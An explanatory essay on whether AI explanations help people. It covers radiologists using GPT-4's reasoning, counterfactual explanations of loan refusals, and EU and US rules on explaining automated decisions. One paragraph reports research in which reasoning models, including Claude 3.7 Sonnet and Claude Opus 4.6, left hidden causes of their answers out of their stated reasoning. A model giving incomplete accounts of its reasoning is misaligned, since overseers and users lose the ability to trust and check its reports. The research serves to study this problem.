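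Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes.

Their other results cast doubt on this explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and the one extra patient it diagnosed correctly (16 of 20 instead of 15) could account for much of the 7.2-point gain. The researchers therefore separately analysed the patients for whom every format was equally right or equally wrong. Among these, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases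 in which the AI's help mattered more. In a different analysis, which adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis (25 to 31%). When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. Careful checking should have made them more hesitant when the reasoning was wrong. Radiologists who saw the list did clearly worse, following a wrong first suggestion 63 to 80% of the time. The reasoning may therefore be a better format than the list but still not a good way to detect errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

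Even sound reasoning may leave out what led the model to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models can also leave out causes. Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward for even numbers, but that single case does not show whether such omissions have become rarer.

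How much an omission from a model's explanation matters depends on what the user wants to know. A radiologist can check a scan for the shadow a model describes, whatever led the model to its diagnosis. But suppose she writes that she suspects a tumour and asks for a second opinion. If the model agrees because of her remark but cites only the scan, she may think it reached the same conclusion independently, and she could not discover the mistake by checking its argument. She could instead ask again in a new conversation without mentioning her suspicion, which is a simple version of the experiments researchers use to test for causes.

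### Why a true explanation can fail

Checking an explanation takes effort. In Spitzer's study, the patient descriptions averaged 55 words and the model's reasoning averaged 189, so a radiologist who wanted to check the advice had to read an explanation more than three times as long as the patient description. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers tried to make people think more, for instance by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. This reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more good advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for any company that wants people to keep using its product.

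People also need knowledge to understand an explanation. Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, says that clinicians need to understand the explanation and what it communicates. If an explanation highlights a bone, the clinician has to realise that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia and that the model may be using it as a sign of age. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that people without expertise are more likely to over-rely on AI because they are less able to judge whether it is right.

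Novices may be more easily satisfied with explanations than experts are. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, showed ten novices and ten machine learning experts several kinds of explanation, including charts of how much each input contributed to a prediction. Novices tended to rate the explanations more favourably, while experts more often found them incomplete. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

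Some people cannot use the usual visual explanations. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations with users. Most relied on visual formats, and only one included participants who reported impaired vision. Peixoto and colleagues also warn that an explanation that works for experts may confuse other people, while one simple enough for everyone may leave out what experts need.

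Even a knowledgeable person who makes the effort needs a way to check the answer that does not depend on the model. If a model mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, its heatmap will probably highlight the shadow and its written reasoning will probably describe a tumour there. Both may accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, even though the answer is wrong. A biopsy or an earlier scan of the same patient would provide an independent check, as the walls did in the maze. Comparing two explanations from the same model is much less useful. *AI Knows Best?* cites research in which people were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but two wrong explanations could reinforce each other.

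Telling people how uncertain the AI is may be more helpful than defending its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, but cites several studies in which information about uncertainty helped people identify unreliable advice or reduced over-reliance. This fits the finding by Bansal and colleagues that a confidence score worked as well as an explanation. But the score has to be accurate, and they had to correct their model's scores before using them because the scores did not match how often the model was right.

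*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. Managers and clinicians then ask what would happen if they changed one of those variables, which the list can't tell them. The paper draws on its authors' own projects, and its lead author works for a company that sells data analysis software, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

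In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 reported difficulty explaining results to end users, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Twenty wanted their explanations to increase trust, but only four had tested them in a user study.

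## Explanations owed to people whom a decision affects

Unlike a doctor who gets advice from an AI model, an applicant can't ignore a bank's model that has refused her a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, say an explanation could help her understand the refusal, give her grounds to contest it, or tell her what to change to get a different answer next time.

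Each aim requires different information. To understand the refusal, she needs to know which facts about her the model used and how they affected the result. To contest it, she needs to see the facts themselves, because one may be wrong, and to know whether the decision was based partly on something the law forbids using, such as her race. To do better next time, she needs to know which things she can change would affect the result, and how much change would be enough.

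### The smallest change that would have altered the outcome

Wachter and colleagues propose the counterfactual explanation, which describes how an applicant's circumstances would have had to differ for the decision to change. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured it. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that alters the outcome. The applicant doesn't have to understand how the model works.

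To find this change, software keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant *x*′ that solves:

min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real applicant, *f* is the model's score, *y*′ is the score she needs, and *d* is the distance between the real and altered applicants. The number *λ* sets the penalty for missing the target, and the software raises it until the altered applicant's score is close enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

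*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much attribute *k* varies between people. If three applicants earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, the median is £30,000. Their incomes differ from it by £10,000, zero and £10,000, and the median of those differences, the MAD, is £10,000. Dividing by the MAD makes a change in pounds comparable with a change in years. This distance also favours explanations that change few attributes.

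Suppose a bank uses three attributes, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job

It lends to anyone who scores at least 24. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has been in her job for two years, so she scores 30 − 24 + 6 = 12. Any of these changes would give her the missing 12 points:

| Change | Size | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
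| Income rises to £42,000 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Debt falls to £6,000 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Years in job rise to 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |

Any mixture of these changes would have a distance of more than 1.2, so the explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of £42,000. With *λ* at 0.05, the search would return £41,000, one point short of the target. With *λ* at 5, its result would be a hundredth of a point short.

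The answer depends on how the software measures distance. Without the division by MAD, the distances would be 12, 6 and 4, and the bank would tell her to stay in her job for four more years. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one may not be the most useful. This applicant may find it much easier to pay off £6,000 than to get a 40% raise.

### When the advice fails

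A counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, but in real life other things often change too. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays £42,000. Her years in the job fall to zero, so she scores 42 − 24 + 0 = 18 and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed to earn £48,000.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats attributes as independent, but argue that an accurate model of how attributes affect one another is very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without one. They also suggest changing linked attributes, such as income and career, together. For this applicant, even a rough rule that a new job resets years in the current job to zero would have prevented the bad advice.

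The model may also change before she applies again. Suppose she spends a year paying off £6,000 of debt. Under the old formula she would score 30 − 12 + 9 = 27 and get the loan. But the bank has retrained its model on newer data, and the formula now multiplies debt by three instead of two. She scores 30 − 18 + 9 = 21, and the bank refuses her. The original explanation was correct, but it described only the model in use at the time. A bank could promise to honour its advice for a year, though that would mean lending to some people whom its newer model rates as too risky.

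Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find errors. If the bank's file is wrong and she really owes only £6,000, she should have scored 24 and got the loan. An explanation that mentions only her income gives her no reason to check the debt. Wachter and colleagues see error-checking as an important use of counterfactuals, but a counterfactual helps people check only the attributes it names. A copy of her data would be more useful here.

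Their own experiment shows how a counterfactual can support a complaint of discrimination. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. The data were known to produce models biased against Black students. According to one Black student's explanation, the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been "white". This is evidence that race affected the prediction. The white students' explanations didn't mention race, but race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

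An explanation has to describe a person who could exist, but with a cruder distance measure, the software produced impossible students, including one with a grade average of −1.6 and another with 8.4.

### What European law requires

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

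Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled that the GDPR does create one, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her information, including a score, that suggested she had very good credit, although the actual assessment had classed her as not creditworthy.

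The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation has to help people exercise their right to contest the decision.

In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so a single sentence about income would probably not be enough. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how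 much the person may see.

This right could still change, because the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights network, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A February 2026 draft from the EU's member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The proposal was still under negotiation that spring.

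The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system must be used for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit assessment, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated refusals.

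It is unclear when people can start using this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July, set no later date for Article 86. But the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For credit assessment and the other listed uses, those rules apply from 2 December 2027, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. Until then, an applicant may be unable to show that the bank's system is covered.

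Another amended provision, which points to the later date, exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps using its current model unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the Court's interpretation of the GDPR should also apply to Article 86. BEUC wants official guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without being asked and give reasons for any refusal to explain. It fears that without guidelines the right could become a formality.

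### What American lenders must say

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must state the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Unlike the EU rules on fully automated decisions, this duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

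In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three key changes. None concerns these notices, but one makes them less useful for contesting a refusal. It effectively ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, which means disadvantaging a protected group through a seemingly neutral practice. If a notice shows that the bank relied on a factor that mainly excludes people from one ethnic group, the applicant now has weaker grounds for a complaint under the Act.

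### Several reasons for one refusal

These duties assume that a refusal has identifiable reasons, but different attribution methods often give different reasons for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

It can occur even with the bank's simple formula. One method multiplies each attribute by its weight. Another, which for a formula like this one gives the same result as SHAP, compares the applicant with the average applicant. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has been in their job for six years. A third method compares her with people who only just got a loan, who on average earn £40,000, owe £14,000 and have been in their jobs for four years. The table shows how many points each method assigns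 to each attribute:

| Method | Income | Debt | Years in job | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times value | +30 | −24 | +6 | Debt |
| Compared with the average applicant | −10 | −4 | −12 | Years in job |
| Compared with people who only just passed | −10 | +4 | −6 | Income |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The last two comparisons are the two methods that the official commentary on Regulation B lists as acceptable for choosing reasons. An American lender could therefore follow the commentary and name either her income or her time in the job as the main reason.

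The bank chooses the method, so it can choose the reason least likely to cause trouble. If years in the job counted against many women returning from maternity leave, for example, the bank might prefer to cite income. The applicant could not know that another accepted method gave a different reason.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows how they can control the amount of disagreement. A bank that does this may face fewer difficult questions about conflicting explanations, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the reasons given are right.

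### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of opaque models. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and an applicant can't tell whether her case is one of them. Rudin recommends instead using a model that people can read in full, such as a short list of rules or a points table.

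The bank's formula is a model of this kind. With the three weights, the required score and the data in her file, the applicant could work out all the counterfactuals herself. She could see what a new job would do to her score and find the mistake in her recorded debt. The bank could still emphasise one reason in its letter, but it couldn't hide the others. However, a readable formula can still be unfair, and one with 200 variables would be hardly easier to read than a neural network.

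The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and neural networks clearly do far better on images and ordinary text. Rudin argues that the difference is often small or absent for tables of meaningful variables, such as credit histories. In one of her examples, a few rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending.

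Even a small difference in accuracy can matter in lending. If a complex model were right one percentage point more often than a simpler one, it would make 1,000 fewer mistakes in 100,000 applications, and some of the mistakes avoided would be refusals of people who would have repaid. Wachter and colleagues also object that a strict legal duty to explain a model's internal logic to the public could stop companies from using many standard methods. Even their small network for predicting law students' grades had 941 weights.

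As a compromise, Rudin suggested forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A regulator could require a bank to train both kinds on the same data and report the difference in performance. This seems reasonable for credit, because the bank already has the data and the applicant has no other way to find out whether an opaque model was necessary.

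### Whether explanations help people win

There is little evidence that explanations of models help people overturn decisions. Wachter and colleagues tested whether software could generate counterfactuals but did not test whether applicants benefited from them. BEUC's paper makes a legal case for linking explanations to complaints but gives no figures on how often people complain or succeed.

CK's experience shows how slow the process can be, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for so long. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. The company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected her application. More than five years later, the Court of Justice clarified her rights and left the Austrian court to decide the case.

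Seeing the data behind a decision can help the people it affects. In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with more expert help than most applicants get. About a quarter found and disputed errors that might affect their credit scores, and roughly four in five of these people got a report changed. But only about one in eight of all participants saw a score change. The study concerned errors in people's records, not explanations of a model's decision.

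A direct test would be fairly simple. A lender could randomly send refused applicants its usual letter, a counterfactual, or a copy of their data with the main reasons for the refusal. Researchers could then count how many people in each group found errors, had the refusal reversed, or got a loan within two years. They would also need to count those who followed the advice and were refused again.
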